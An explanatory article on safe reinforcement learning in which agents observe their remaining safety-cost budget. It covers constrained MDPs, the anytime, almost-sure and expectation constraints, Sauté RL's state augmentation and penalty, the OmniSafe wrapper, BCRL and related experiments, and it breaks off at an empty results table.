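# Agents that observe their remaining safety budget

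## Limits on total cost, and why an agent must know what it has spent

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Safe reinforcement learning also tracks a safety cost, which increases whenever the agent does something harmful, risky or against the rules. The designer often sets a budget, which is the most safety cost the agent may accumulate in one episode (one run of the task from start to finish). A budget-aware agent observes at every step how much of that budget remains and can choose its next action accordingly.

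Most agents in safe reinforcement learning do not observe their remaining safety budget. They receive the position of the car or the angles of the robot's joints, and training pushes their average cost under the limit. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead shows the agent its remaining budget and penalises it for overspending. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) lets the agent track its spending and removes the actions that would take it over the limit. Both are based on the observation that, under a limit on total cost, what the agent can safely do depends on what it has already spent, so an agent that cannot see its past spending has to be either too cautious or unsafe.

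### Markov decision processes

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step t, the process is in some state s_t, and the agent picks an action a_t and collects a reward r_t. The process then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions using a policy π, which gives either one action or a probability distribution over actions for each state.

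To compare policies one needs a score, and the usual score is the value function, the average total reward from a given starting state s:

V^π(s) = E[ r_0 + γ_r r_1 + γ_r² r_2 + … ]

E is the average over everything random. The discount γ_r, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. With γ_r = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

The highest value that any policy can reach, V*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

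V*(s) = max over actions a of ( r(s, a) + γ_r E[ V*(s′) ] )

where s′ is the next state. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the past. Under mild conditions, then, an optimal policy needs no memory: how the car got to the junction has no bearing on the best way out of it. Reinforcement learning algorithms lean on this fact constantly, and a limit on total cost can break it.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the same model with three additions: a safety cost c_t ≥ 0 at each step, a discount γ_s for that cost, and a budget B. The total cost of an episode is

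C = c_0 + γ_s c_1 + γ_s² c_2 + …

and the agent must maximise reward while keeping C within B. The cost discount deserves some suspicion. With γ_s = 0.99, harm at step 100 uses up only 37 per cent of the budget that the same harm would have used at the start, which is hard to defend if the budget stands for fuel or a dose of radiation. Sootla and colleagues keep γ_s in their theory but set it to 1 for Sauté RL in all their experiments. The examples below also use no discounting.

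### Three kinds of limit

C varies from episode to episode, so "C within B" is not yet a definite requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. Budget-aware agents need two of these, plus the anytime constraint, which McMahan and Zhu were the first to study formally. C_t denotes the running total up to and including step t.

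- Expectation constraint: E[C] ≤ B. The average total over many episodes stays within the budget.
- Almost-sure constraint: P(C ≤ B) = 1. The total stays within the budget in every episode, with probability one.
- Anytime constraint: P(C_t ≤ B at every step t) = 1. The running total never exceeds the budget at any point, with probability one.

An expectation constraint limits only the average cost, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that occasionally scuffs a box, but it is less suitable for an aircraft. Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing, where a 0.99 probability of landing safely may not be good enough.

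The almost-sure and anytime constraints are equivalent when costs are never negative. The running total then never falls, so if it ends within the budget B, it was within B at every earlier step. This also holds with discounting, because each discounted cost is still at least zero. Wachi and colleagues prove the same fact in a form that is easier for an agent to use. They show that the total stays within the limit exactly when the cost of each step is no larger than the remaining budget (rescaled if costs are discounted).

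When costs can be negative, a policy can satisfy the almost-sure constraint but violate the anytime constraint. In McMahan and Zhu's example of a car, fuel burned is the cost, the capacity of the tank is the budget, and refuelling is a negative cost. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres and starts full. A route that burns 60 litres and then adds 30 at a station has a total cost of 30, which is within the budget, so it satisfies the almost-sure constraint. But the car would run out of fuel ten litres short of the station, because a car "cannot run on expected or future gas", as McMahan and Zhu put it. The anytime constraint rules this route out because the running total would reach 60.

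The anytime constraint is therefore the strictest of the three. It implies the almost-sure constraint, which implies the expectation constraint. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) compares the three, again with costs that may be negative. The expectation constraint limits the average final total, the almost-sure constraint limits the worst possible final total, and the anytime constraint limits the worst possible running total at any step.

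### A two-step example

The budget is 1. Step one costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At step two the agent can take a shortcut, which costs 1 and earns 10, or wait, which costs and earns nothing.

An agent that sees its spending takes the shortcut if step one cost nothing, and waits if step one cost 1, because the budget is then gone. It earns 10 half the time, so 5 on average. It spends exactly 1 in every episode, so it never exceeds the budget.

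Now suppose the agent does not see what step one cost. The probability p that it takes the shortcut then cannot depend on that cost. With probability p/2, the first cost was 1 and the agent takes the shortcut, for a total of 2. To be safe in every episode, the agent must have p = 0, which means it always waits and earns nothing.

Under an expectation constraint, the same agent, which can't observe what it has spent, can take the shortcut more often. Step one costs 0.5 on average, and taking the shortcut with probability p adds p, so the average total, 0.5 + p, stays within the budget as long as p is at most one half. When p is one half, the agent earns 5 on average and overspends in a quarter of episodes.

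| Agent at step two | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees its spending, takes the shortcut only after a zero cost | 5 | 1 | none |
| Does not see it, always waits | 0 | 0.5 | none |
| Does not see it, tosses a coin | 5 | 1 | 1 in 4 |

The agents in the top and bottom rows have the same average reward and the same average cost, but they take the shortcut in different episodes.

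A strict constraint can reduce reward even for an agent that sees its spending. If the higher of the two first costs is 0.5 instead of 1, the strict agent still earns 5, because the remaining half unit is not enough for a shortcut. An agent under the expectation constraint can now take the shortcut three times in four and earn 7.5. Wachi and colleagues describe this as the usual trade-off, since constraints that must hold with probability one bring more safety but usually less reward.

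The example is a special case of a construction by McMahan and Zhu, who let the budget be any positive number and the shortcut's reward any large number x. The agent that sees its spending earns x/2. The one that does not earns 0, and since x can be as large as one likes, so can the gap. Their Proposition 1 draws the general conclusion: under anytime constraints, policies that ignore past cost can be arbitrarily suboptimal, even with one state, two actions and two steps. Forgetting a single step is enough, because for any step before the last they can build a process in which the cost of that one step decides everything. (What the agent has to keep is the running total rather than the whole list of costs, as they go on to prove.)

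McMahan and Zhu use the same example to show that training the unseeing agent under an expectation constraint with a tighter budget is not an adequate fix. The budget must shrink to 0.5 to prevent every overspend, and at 0.5 the agent can only wait.

They also use a variant in which step one costs 50 with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing. The average first cost is still 0.5, so the coin toss is still allowed, and one episode in 200 ends with a total cost of 51 against a budget of 1. This variant is a little unfair as a comparison, since the first cost alone breaks the budget and no agent could have avoided it, but it shows that a constraint on expected cost does not cap a rare loss.

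### Two safe paths that cross

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to Sauté RL that introduces a method called Simmer, gives the example of a robot that must cross a hazardous area to reach its goal. The robot incurs a cost for every unit of time it spends inside. Two paths, one green and one blue, lead through the area and intersect in the middle. The robot stays within the limit if it follows either path from start to finish, but exceeds it if it reaches the intersection on the green path and leaves on the blue one.

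Suppose the budget is 10. The green path costs 7 before the crossing and 3 after it, and the blue path costs 3 before and 7 after. Either path costs 10 in total, but switching from green to blue at the crossing costs 14, which exceeds the budget. The robot's position at the crossing is the same whichever way it came, so a policy that receives only the position has to treat both arrivals alike. A policy that also receives the remaining budget, 3 after green and 7 after blue, can treat them differently and stay within the limit.

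In the Simmer paper, Sootla and colleagues argue that the remaining budget is often crucial under expectation constraints too. As a claim about the best possible policy, this is hard to reconcile with the classical theory. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that if a problem with M constraints on expected discounted totals has any acceptable policy, it has an optimal one that looks only at the current state and uses at most M more actions than a policy with no randomness. With one constraint, such a policy randomizes between two actions in at most one state. The coin toss in the two-step example is a policy of this kind, and it earns the same 5 as the agent that sees its spending. So under a limit on average cost, at least where reward and cost share one discount, remembering past cost does not increase the best achievable average reward, though it does give control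 over individual episodes. Sootla and colleagues also report that Simmer, which adjusts the budget over the course of training as well, made learning under average limits more stable. That is a reason to show an agent its budget during learning, even where the best policy does not need it.

### Lagrangian training

The usual way to train an agent under an expectation constraint is a Lagrangian method. The algorithm picks a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and trains the policy to maximise average reward minus λ times the amount by which average cost exceeds B. When reward and cost share a discount, this is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward r − λc. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the measured average cost with B, raising λ if the cost was above B and lowering it if the cost was below. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that the agent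 may break the limit during learning if λ is too small, and may learn too slowly if λ starts too large. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces violations during training to a multiplier that overshoots and oscillates, and damps it with a standard controller from engineering. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) offers another controller for the same purpose. In all these methods, the policy receives only the state, and λ stays the same throughout an episode, however much cost the agent has already incurred.

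The two-step example shows both problems with the method. The shortcut is worth 10 − λ. While λ is below 10, the agent always takes the shortcut, the average cost is 1.5, and λ rises. Once λ passes 10, the agent always waits, the average cost drops to 0.5, and λ falls. The agent is willing to mix the two only when λ is exactly 10, and even then λ doesn't indicate which episodes have enough budget left for the shortcut.

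Sootla and colleagues found something similar in simulation, where they trained a Lagrangian agent to balance a double pendulum with a budget of 40. The limit applied only to average cost, and the agent met it, but the cost of individual episodes varied widely because the policy prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They had designed the environment so that task performance and safety would conflict, so the result doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere. They also tried the damped multiplier of Stooke and colleagues, which made training somewhat steadier, but the final policies performed much like those of the plain Lagrangian method.

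## How the remaining budget enters the agent's state

A Lagrangian policy observes only the ordinary state. To show the agent its budget, a designer adds the remaining budget z, a single number, to what the policy observes and defines a rule that updates z after every step. Without discounting, z starts at the full budget B and the rule subtracts the cost of each step. Discounting adds one more operation to the rule.

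### Deriving the update

A cost c_t at step t uses up γ_s^t c_t of the budget. When the agent is about to act at step t, the part of B that it has not yet used is

w_t = B − ( c_0 + γ_s c_1 + … + γ_s^(t−1) c_(t−1) )

and the action then lowers this to w_(t+1) = w_t − γ_s^t c_t. The formula is correct but awkward. The factor γ_s^t changes with time, so an agent that observes w would also need a clock to work out what an action will use up.

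Sootla and colleagues remove the need for a clock by dividing w_t by γ_s^t. The result is z_t, and substituting it gives

z_(t+1) = ( w_t − γ_s^t c_t ) / γ_s^(t+1) = ( z_t − c_t ) / γ_s, with z_0 = B.

The rule is now the same at every step. Dividing by γ_s^t adjusts the remaining budget for discounting, so z_t is the largest cost the agent could incur at step t without breaking the limit. Since γ_s^t is positive, z_t and w_t always have the same sign, so the running total is within B exactly when z_t is at or above zero.

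The table applies the rule with B = 10 and a steep discount, γ_s = 0.9.

| Step | z before acting | Cost | Share of B used | B left after the step, not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 8.89 | 3 | 2.70 | 5.30 |
| 2 | 6.54 | 0 | 0 | 5.30 |
| 3 | 7.27 | 4 | 2.92 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 3.63 | | | |

At step 2 the agent incurs no cost, and z rises by a ninth, from 6.54 to 7.27, because any later cost will count for less. Without discounting (γ_s = 1), z never rises.

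### Why the state and z are enough

Suppose two episodes reach the same state s with the same z by different routes. From there, each action has the same next-state probabilities, rewards and costs in both episodes, and the same amount of further cost fits in the budget. The best continuation is therefore the same in both, and the agent gains nothing by remembering the route. The robot at the crossing of the green and blue paths needs to know that it has 3 units left, but not how it used the other 7.

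In other words, the pair (s, z) is the state of a new Markov decision process, with no separate constraint. Sootla and colleagues prove that its optimal value function satisfies a Bellman equation of the usual form,

V*(s, z) = max over actions a of ( r̃(s, z, a) + γ_r E[ V*(s′, z′) ] )

where z′ = (z − c)/γ_s and r̃ is the ordinary reward until the agent overspends, and a penalty afterwards. It follows that an optimal policy needs only s and z. The proof assumes that the actions form a closed and bounded set, that rewards are bounded and reasonably continuous, and that the probabilities of the next state vary smoothly with the current state and action. Many simulated robots meet these conditions.

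Sootla and colleagues prove their theorem for episodes that never end but, as is common in the field, use finite ones in practice. When an episode has a fixed length, the right behaviour also depends on how many steps are left, since 3 units of budget call for different behaviour with two steps to go than with two hundred. Strictly, the policy in a finite episode should receive the time as well, whether or not it has a budget.

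### The environment wrapper

Sootla and colleagues present Sauté as a change to the environment that requires almost no change to the learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning software, the environment is a program with two main functions. "Reset" starts an episode and returns the first observation. "Step" takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and, in safe reinforcement learning, the cost. A wrapper is a layer of code around this program with the same two functions, so any algorithm that can use the original can use the wrapped version.

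OmniSafe (2023), a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, contains a Sauté wrapper that works as follows:

1. At reset, the wrapper sets z to 1 and appends it to the observation, which becomes one entry longer.
2. At each step, it passes the agent's action to the original environment and collects the next observation, the reward and the cost.
3. It subtracts the cost divided by B from z, then divides the result by γ_s.
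4. If z is no longer above zero, it replaces the reward with a fixed penalty.
5. It appends the new z to the observation and returns everything to the learning algorithm.

The starting value is 1 because the code works with z/B, the fraction of the budget that remains. Dividing both sides of the update by B gives the same rule with c/B in place of c. Sootla and colleagues call this the only trick in their implementation. The scaling keeps the extra input on a modest scale whatever units the cost is in, which usually helps a neural network. The scaled value drops below zero when the agent overspends, and it can climb above 1 when γ_s is below 1, although Sootla and colleagues write that it is always between zero and one. At γ_s = 0.99, it rises from 1 to 2.73 after a hundred steps without cost.

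OmniSafe's code differs from the Sauté paper in ways that affect what the agent learns. In the paper, the agent keeps its ordinary reward as long as z is at least zero, but OmniSafe requires z to be above zero, so it penalises an agent that has spent exactly its budget. In the two-step example, OmniSafe's wrapper would penalise the best policy, which spends exactly 1 out of a budget of 1. Where costs can take any value, the conditions of Sootla and colleagues' theorem no longer hold under the stricter test, and the agent may have no best amount to spend because it can always bring z a little closer to zero.

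OmniSafe also converts the user's undiscounted budget for an episode of T steps into a discounted one, by multiplying it by (1 − γ_s^T) / ((1 − γ_s) T). The result is the discounted cost of an agent that spreads the total evenly over the episode. With T = 1,000 and γ_s = 0.99, a budget of 25 becomes about 2.5. The formula divides by zero at γ_s = 1, the setting in Sauté's own experiments, so a user who wants no discounting has to use a value just under 1.

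The code also seems to reset z too early at the end of an episode. It sets z back to 1 before appending it to the final observation. When a time limit cuts an episode short, many algorithms estimate future reward from that observation, so they would make the estimate as if none of the budget had been used.

Sootla and colleagues applied their wrapper to five algorithms. Three of them (PPO, TRPO and SAC) learn directly from trial and error, and two (MBPO and PETS) also learn a model of the environment and use it to train the policy or to plan. On a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright with a budget of 30, they tested the policies from five training runs of each trial-and-error algorithm on 100 episodes per run. No episode with the wrapper went over budget, while the Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms exceeded it in some episodes. The two model-based algorithms also stayed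 within budget but lost some performance.

The wrapper makes learning harder in one respect, because the policy must cover every combination of state and remaining budget. Sootla and colleagues warn that this may require more data than a Lagrangian method, and that each further constraint would add another number to the state. They suggest that an algorithm could offset some of the extra data requirement by using the update rule for z, which is known in advance, at least where the cost function is given.

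### What z leaves out

If B = 100, γ_s = 0.99, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step, then z after the first step is (100 − 1)/0.99 = 100. The same holds at every later step, so the policy always observes a full budget, even though the undiscounted cost reaches 1,000 after a thousand steps and keeps growing without bound. The agent never breaks its discounted limit, because the discounted costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … sum to 100.

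A steady cost of (1 − γ_s)B per step keeps z at its starting value. If the agent in the example incurs 0.9 per step instead, z grows, reaching about 117 after a hundred steps. At 1.1 per step, z falls slowly at first and then faster, dropping below zero after 239 steps. A discounted budget therefore limits the rate of harm more than the total. If the designer meant to set a fixed total, z does not show when the agent exceeds it. Setting γ_s to 1 avoids this problem.

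Whatever the discount, the guarantee covers only harm that the cost function records. In one of Sootla and colleagues' test tasks, a robot arm incurs a cost only within 0.5 units of a marked point. If a real arm with this cost function knocked over an object a metre from that point, z would not change, and the policy would go on acting as though nothing had happened.

Even for recorded costs, the policy needs both s and z to estimate risk. Sootla and colleagues describe z as a risk indicator that the policy can learn to interpret as the distance to a violation. This distance is in units of cost, and five units may be plenty for a robot on an open floor but far too little for one at the edge of a hazard.

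### Earlier versions of the idea

Sootla and colleagues trace their method back to control theory, and specifically to *Nonlinear control synthesis under double constraints*, by Daryin and Kurzhanski (2005). In their account, Daryin and Kurzhanski studied a system that obeys known equations and responds to a control signal u and an unknown disturbance. The control signal had a maximum strength at every moment, and also a limit on its total energy over the whole run. To avoid handling two kinds of limit at once, Daryin and Kurzhanski turned the energy limit into an extra state variable. In the notation used for budgets, and leaving out a weighting of u, it follows

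dz/dt = −‖u(t)‖², with z = B at the start and z ≥ 0 at the end.

This is the undiscounted update in continuous time, with energy as the cost. Checking z once at the end is enough because z never rises. The main difference from reinforcement learning is that Daryin and Kurzhanski could compute a policy from known equations, whereas a learning agent has to discover how its environment responds.

Bäuerle and Ott (2011) added a similar variable to the state while studying risk. They wanted to minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the total cost, which is the average total cost over the worst episodes, such as the worst 5 per cent. An extra unit of cost then matters only if the episode is heading for that worst group, and the agent can't tell this from the current state alone. Sootla and colleagues credit this paper and an earlier thesis by Ott with showing that the best policy for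 this problem must depend on the accumulated cost as well as the state.

Chow and colleagues (2017) brought this into reinforcement learning and made CVaR a constraint. For some cutoff ν, they require

ν + E[ max(C − ν, 0) ] / (1 − α) ≤ B

where C is the total cost of an episode and 1 − α is the share of worst cases, for example 0.05. They add a number x to the state, which starts at ν and follows x_(t+1) = (x_t − c_t)/γ_s.

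Apart from the starting value, this is the update rule that Sauté used five years later. The starting value matters because the algorithm adjusts ν during training, so x measures the distance to a moving cutoff for bad episodes, not the remaining budget. Chow and colleagues also needed a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the constraint. Sauté starts the same variable at B and replaces the multiplier with a penalty for exceeding the budget. Sootla and colleagues admit that the change in starting value looks subtle, but they credit it with making the wrapper possible and letting one policy work for many budgets.

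### A multiplier in the state instead

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2021), whose work Sootla and colleagues also review, give the policy a different number to observe. Their task never ends, and the limit applies to the average cost per step in the long run, which can be called b. They use a Lagrange multiplier λ, but the policy observes it, and it goes on changing while the policy runs. After every T_0 steps, the new value is

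λ ← max( 0, λ + η × (average cost over those steps − b) )

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With b = 0.1 and η = 1, a stretch with an average cost of 0.3 raises λ by 0.2, and the policy becomes more careful. After a stretch that costs less than 0.1 per step, λ falls and the policy can relax.

So λ and z both depend on past costs, but they measure different things. A λ of 3 means that the policy should give up 3 units of reward to avoid 1 unit of cost, but it doesn't specify how much more cost is allowed. z is that remaining amount. When it is 3, the policy has 3 units of cost left and must learn how much reward to give up to avoid using them.

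The guarantees also differ. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that some policy of their kind keeps the average over an infinite run within the limit with probability one, but this doesn't cap the total over any finite stretch. An agent that played the two-step example repeatedly, updating λ only between rounds, would still end some rounds with a total of 2.

Sootla and colleagues argue that the multiplier is unnecessary because an agent can track its accumulated cost instead. This seems right for a budget that applies to each episode, but it is less convincing for a task without end. If some cost is unavoidable in such a task, any undiscounted budget would eventually run out, and a limit on average cost may be the only kind that makes sense.

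### One policy for many budgets

In the undivided update, B only sets the starting value of z, so an agent in state s with 40 units left should act the same way whether it started with 40 or with 60 and used 20. Training a policy on one budget therefore also gives it some training on smaller ones, but only in the states it reaches after using part of the budget.

If z is scaled to start at 1 in training, its divisor must stay fixed when the budget later changes. For a policy trained with a budget of 60, z should start at 40/60, or 0.67, when the budget is 40. If the code divided by the new budget instead, z would start every episode at 1, and the policy could not distinguish a budget of 40 from one of 80.

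Sootla and colleagues tested this flexibility by training separate sets of policies with budgets of 40, 60 and 80, then running the ones trained at 60 with budgets of 40 and 80. These performed about as well as the policies trained for those budgets, but a few episodes went over the limit. Sootla and colleagues then trained another set of policies with the starting budget drawn at random from between 5 and 100. These policies kept to the limits of 40 and 80 more reliably than those trained only at 60.

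The likely explanation is that training at 60 doesn't cover the situations in which these runs begin. Without discounting, z never exceeds 60 in training, so a run at 80 starts with values that are new to the policy. The start of a run at 40 is also new, because in training z reached 40 only after the agent had used 20 units. Random starting budgets cover both cases. However, 40 and 80 are well inside the training range of 5 to 100, so the test provides little evidence about budgets outside it.

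The Simmer method also varies the starting budget, but does so to reduce violations during training. Sootla and colleagues had noticed in earlier trials that agents with small budgets usually produced smaller bursts of cost while they learned. Simmer therefore starts with a strict budget and loosens it towards the real one. In one version, a standard controller from engineering compares the measured cost with a schedule of rising budgets and adjusts the next budget based on the current gap between the two and the sum of recent gaps. In the other, a small learning algorithm decides after each round of training whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. It receives the largest reward for lowering the budget when costs are too high and for raising it when they are comfortably low. Sootla and colleagues describe both versions as heuristics, because finding the best schedule would itself be a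 hard learning problem.

### Reusing recorded data for any budget

The update rule also helps when the agent learns from recorded data. If a record includes the cost of a step, a program can compute the next z from any starting z, so one recorded step can serve as an example for many budgets. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) use this in BCRL, a method for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot experiment. One of their cases is navigation in the Singapore Strait, where letting a ship learn by trial and error would be unacceptable.

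BCRL first ignores the reward and estimates, for each recorded action, the lowest total cost the agent could still achieve after taking it. It then assigns each recorded step a random budget between this lowest cost and the largest possible total, and computes the next budget. Finally, it trains an ordinary offline algorithm on the enlarged data. An action counts as safe only if its lowest achievable cost is within the remaining budget z. When transitions are random, Brahmanage and Kumar replace the exact update with a different one.

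They compared BCRL with four other methods that can adapt to different budgets. One is the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT, 2023), a sequence model that takes a target cost as part of its input, and the others are CAPS, CCAC and LSPC, all from 2025. The test covered 38 simulated tasks in three groups, with three training runs, three budgets and 20 test episodes for each result. Costs are fractions of the budget, so a value above 1 means the average cost exceeded the budget.

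| Method | SafetyGym, 21 tasks: reward / cost | BulletGym, 8 tasks: reward / cost | MetaDrive, 9 tasks: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |

In each group, BCRL has the highest reward among the methods whose average cost is within the limit. It leads CAPS by only 0.02 on SafetyGym and 0.01 on BulletGym, but on the driving tasks of MetaDrive it is well ahead of CDT, the next best safe method. The ranking also varies by task. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, CDT scored 1.00 with a cost near zero, while BCRL scored 0.93.

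BCRL is designed to meet an expectation constraint, which limits only the average cost, so individual results can be much worse than these averages. On a task called PointButton1, its cost averaged 0.79 of the budget with a spread of 2.10, so some results must have been far over the limit. Sauté is designed to keep every episode within budget, a stricter requirement that this comparison doesn't test.

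For the ship task, Brahmanage and Kumar trained the methods on historical tracks and measured how often each one completed the voyage and how often it came too close to other vessels. BCRL completed the voyage 88 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for CAPS, 23 per cent for LSPC and 0 per cent for CCAC. BCRL's rate of close encounters was 0.26, slightly below the 0.30 of the human tracks. The other three methods had lower rates but completed fewer voyages. CCAC, which completed none, had the lowest rate, at 0.11.

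## Sauté RL: a penalty for overspending

An agent that observes its remaining budget has no reason to stay within it unless overspending reduces its reward. In 2022, Sootla and colleagues trained an agent to balance a simulated double pendulum with z in its observation but no penalty for overspending. It behaved much like an agent with no limit. Sauté therefore changes the reward as well as the state.

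### The reshaped reward

Sauté replaces the ordinary reward with

r̃_n(s, z, a) = r(s, a) if z ≥ 0
r̃_n(s, z, a) = −n if z < 0

Sootla and colleagues write the task as a cost to minimise, so their penalty is +n. Because safety costs are never negative, z can't return to zero once it is negative, and an agent that overspends receives −n at every step until the episode ends. An agent that has used exactly its whole budget, so that z is zero, still receives its ordinary reward.

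In an episode that never ends, the penalties from the moment the agent overspends add up to n/(1 − γ_r), or 100n when γ_r = 0.99. The total is smaller in a finite episode the later the agent overspends. For example, in a 200-step episode without discounting, the agent receives roughly 200 penalties if it overspends at the start and at most one if it overspends on the last step.

Read literally, the formula uses the budget before the action, so the action that breaks the limit still receives its ordinary reward and the penalty starts one step later. If the limit is first broken on the last step, there is no penalty. OmniSafe's wrapper avoids this by updating z before it sets the reward.

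The designer must also consider the ordinary rewards when choosing n. Suppose a robot earns −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. With n = 0, overspending would raise its reward to 0 per step from then on. The code of Sootla and colleagues sets the reward of an overspent agent to 0 by default, assuming that ordinary rewards are never negative, but they choose another value for some environments.

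### What the theorems prove

Theorem 1 covers deterministic tasks, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. It states that an optimal policy for any one of these problems is optimal for all of them:

- maximise the total reward subject to C ≤ B;
- maximise, over policies, the lowest value of (total reward + λ(B − C)) over all λ ≥ 0;
- maximise the total of the reshaped reward with an infinite penalty.

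This is because all three problems give a policy the same score. If the policy stays within budget, the minimum over λ in the second problem occurs at λ = 0, where the score is the ordinary total reward. If the policy overspends, λ can grow without bound and push the score to minus infinity, as an infinite penalty would. The third problem checks the budget at every step and the first only at the end, but with non-negative costs the two checks agree.

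When outcomes are random, the Lagrangian problem differs from the other two because its usual form limits only the average of C. The coin-tossing agent in the two-step example satisfies that limit, but it would score minus infinity under an infinite penalty.

Theorem 2 covers random outcomes and a finite n. Its first part is the Bellman equation on the pair (s, z) from the previous section. Its second part concerns what happens as the penalty grows:

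V*_n(s, z) falls steadily towards V*_∞(s, z) as n → ∞

where V*_n is the best achievable value with penalty n. The theorem is about values and does not say that any particular policy becomes safe at some n. Sootla and colleagues also point out that the Bellman equation may fail for the infinite penalty itself, unless one adds further assumptions.

By Theorem 3, if a policy is optimal for the infinite-penalty problem and has finite value, it is also optimal for the problem with an almost-sure constraint, which is to maximise E[total reward] subject to z_t ≥ 0 at every step with probability one. A policy with any chance of overspending would have an average score of minus infinity, so a policy with finite value overspends with probability zero. Among policies that meet this constraint, the reshaped reward equals the ordinary one, so the best policy for one is the best for the other.

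The finite-value condition is important. In McMahan and Zhu's variant of the two-step example, an unavoidable first cost exceeds the budget in one episode in 100. Every policy then scores minus infinity, so the infinite-penalty problem doesn't rank a careful policy above a reckless one.

A designer therefore wants to know the smallest budget that some policy can respect. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes work on this question by Castellano and colleagues (2022), for tasks that end and in which each step either does damage or does not. They calculate how much simulated experience an agent needs to learn the minimum budget, assuming that every possible event has at least some known positive probability. Without this assumption, a rare source of damage might never appear in the data.

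### What a finite penalty leaves open

No computer can train an agent on infinite rewards, so in practice n is finite and Theorem 3 does not apply. Sootla and colleagues say that a large n will give a good approximation in many practical cases, but there may be exceptions. They give no bound on how often the best policy for a given n will overspend.

Exceptions are easy to construct. Suppose an agent has no budget left and one step to go. A shortcut earns 10 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing 1, and waiting earns nothing. An almost-sure constraint requires the agent to wait. With a penalty of n, applied at once, the shortcut is worth

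0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × n

on average, which is positive for any n below 9,990. At n = 200, which Sootla and colleagues used for the double pendulum, the best policy takes the shortcut and occasionally overspends. A larger n fixes this case, but a shortcut with a small enough risk would defeat the larger n too.

In some tasks, no finite penalty n is large enough to stop an optimal agent from ever overspending. Suppose the agent chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, receives reward x, and overspends with probability x². Only x = 0 is safe with probability one. But for small x, the reward grows in proportion to x while the expected penalty grows in proportion to x², so some small positive speed is always better than 0. The best choice is roughly x = 1/(2n). At n = 200, the agent still overspends about once in 160,000 episodes, a rate most designers would accept.

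All three theorems also concern optimal policies. A neural network trained for a limited time only approximates an optimal policy, and its errors can cause overspending that the optimal policy for the same n would avoid. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether Sauté prevents overspending in practice.

### The experiments of 2022

Sootla and colleagues tested Sauté on four kinds of simulated task. Each test used five training runs per method and 100 test episodes per run (25 for PETS), and measured performance with the ordinary reward. They mainly compared Sauté with Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds a limit on average cost into each policy update.

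In the pendulum task, the agent has to swing a pole upright with a safety budget of 30. The safety cost is highest when the pole leans 25 degrees to one side, and falls to zero 50 degrees away from that angle in either direction. The upright position lies inside this zone and incurs a cost of 0.5 per step, so the agent has to use some of its budget to complete the task. With the Sauté wrapper, none of the three trial-and-error algorithms went over budget in any episode of this task. Sootla and colleagues describe the resulting policies as safe with probability one, but the tests can't establish that. If 500 independent episodes contain no violation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). That is not far below the 1 per cent risk that the researchers suggest may be too high for landing an aircraft.

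Sauté SAC performed best overall of the three algorithms, but Sootla and colleagues used only TRPO for the remaining tasks. They chose it partly because CPO is a variant of TRPO and partly because Sauté TRPO lost the least performance relative to its Lagrangian counterpart. The later comparisons therefore use the base algorithm most favorable to Sauté.

The double pendulum had a budget of 40 and the same cost function, applied to the first of its two poles. Balancing exactly upright for a full episode of 200 steps would cost 100, so the agent must sacrifice some task performance to stay within budget. CPO and the Lagrangian agent both spent heavily from some starting positions and little from others, and some of their episodes resembled those of an agent with no limit. A limit on average cost allows this, since a cost of 70 from half of the starting positions and 10 from the other half averages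 exactly 40. The environment is deterministic, so the uneven spending came from the policies. Sauté has to satisfy the same limit from every start, and it achieved the best overall result. Sootla and colleagues searched for better settings for the Lagrangian method but found none that clearly improved on the defaults.

The other two tasks were the reacher, in which a robot arm must avoid a marked region (with a budget of 10), and a Safety Gym task in which a wheeled "car" or a simpler "point" robot must go round a large hazard to reach its goal (with a budget of 20 for the point robot). For these tasks, Sootla and colleagues added two more methods to the comparison, the damped Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues and a method that limits the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of episodes (CVaR). The table shows results from data collected during training. Each cost entry gives the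 mean, 90th percentile and 99th percentile, in that order.

| Method | Reacher: return | Reacher: cost | Point robot: return | Point robot: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
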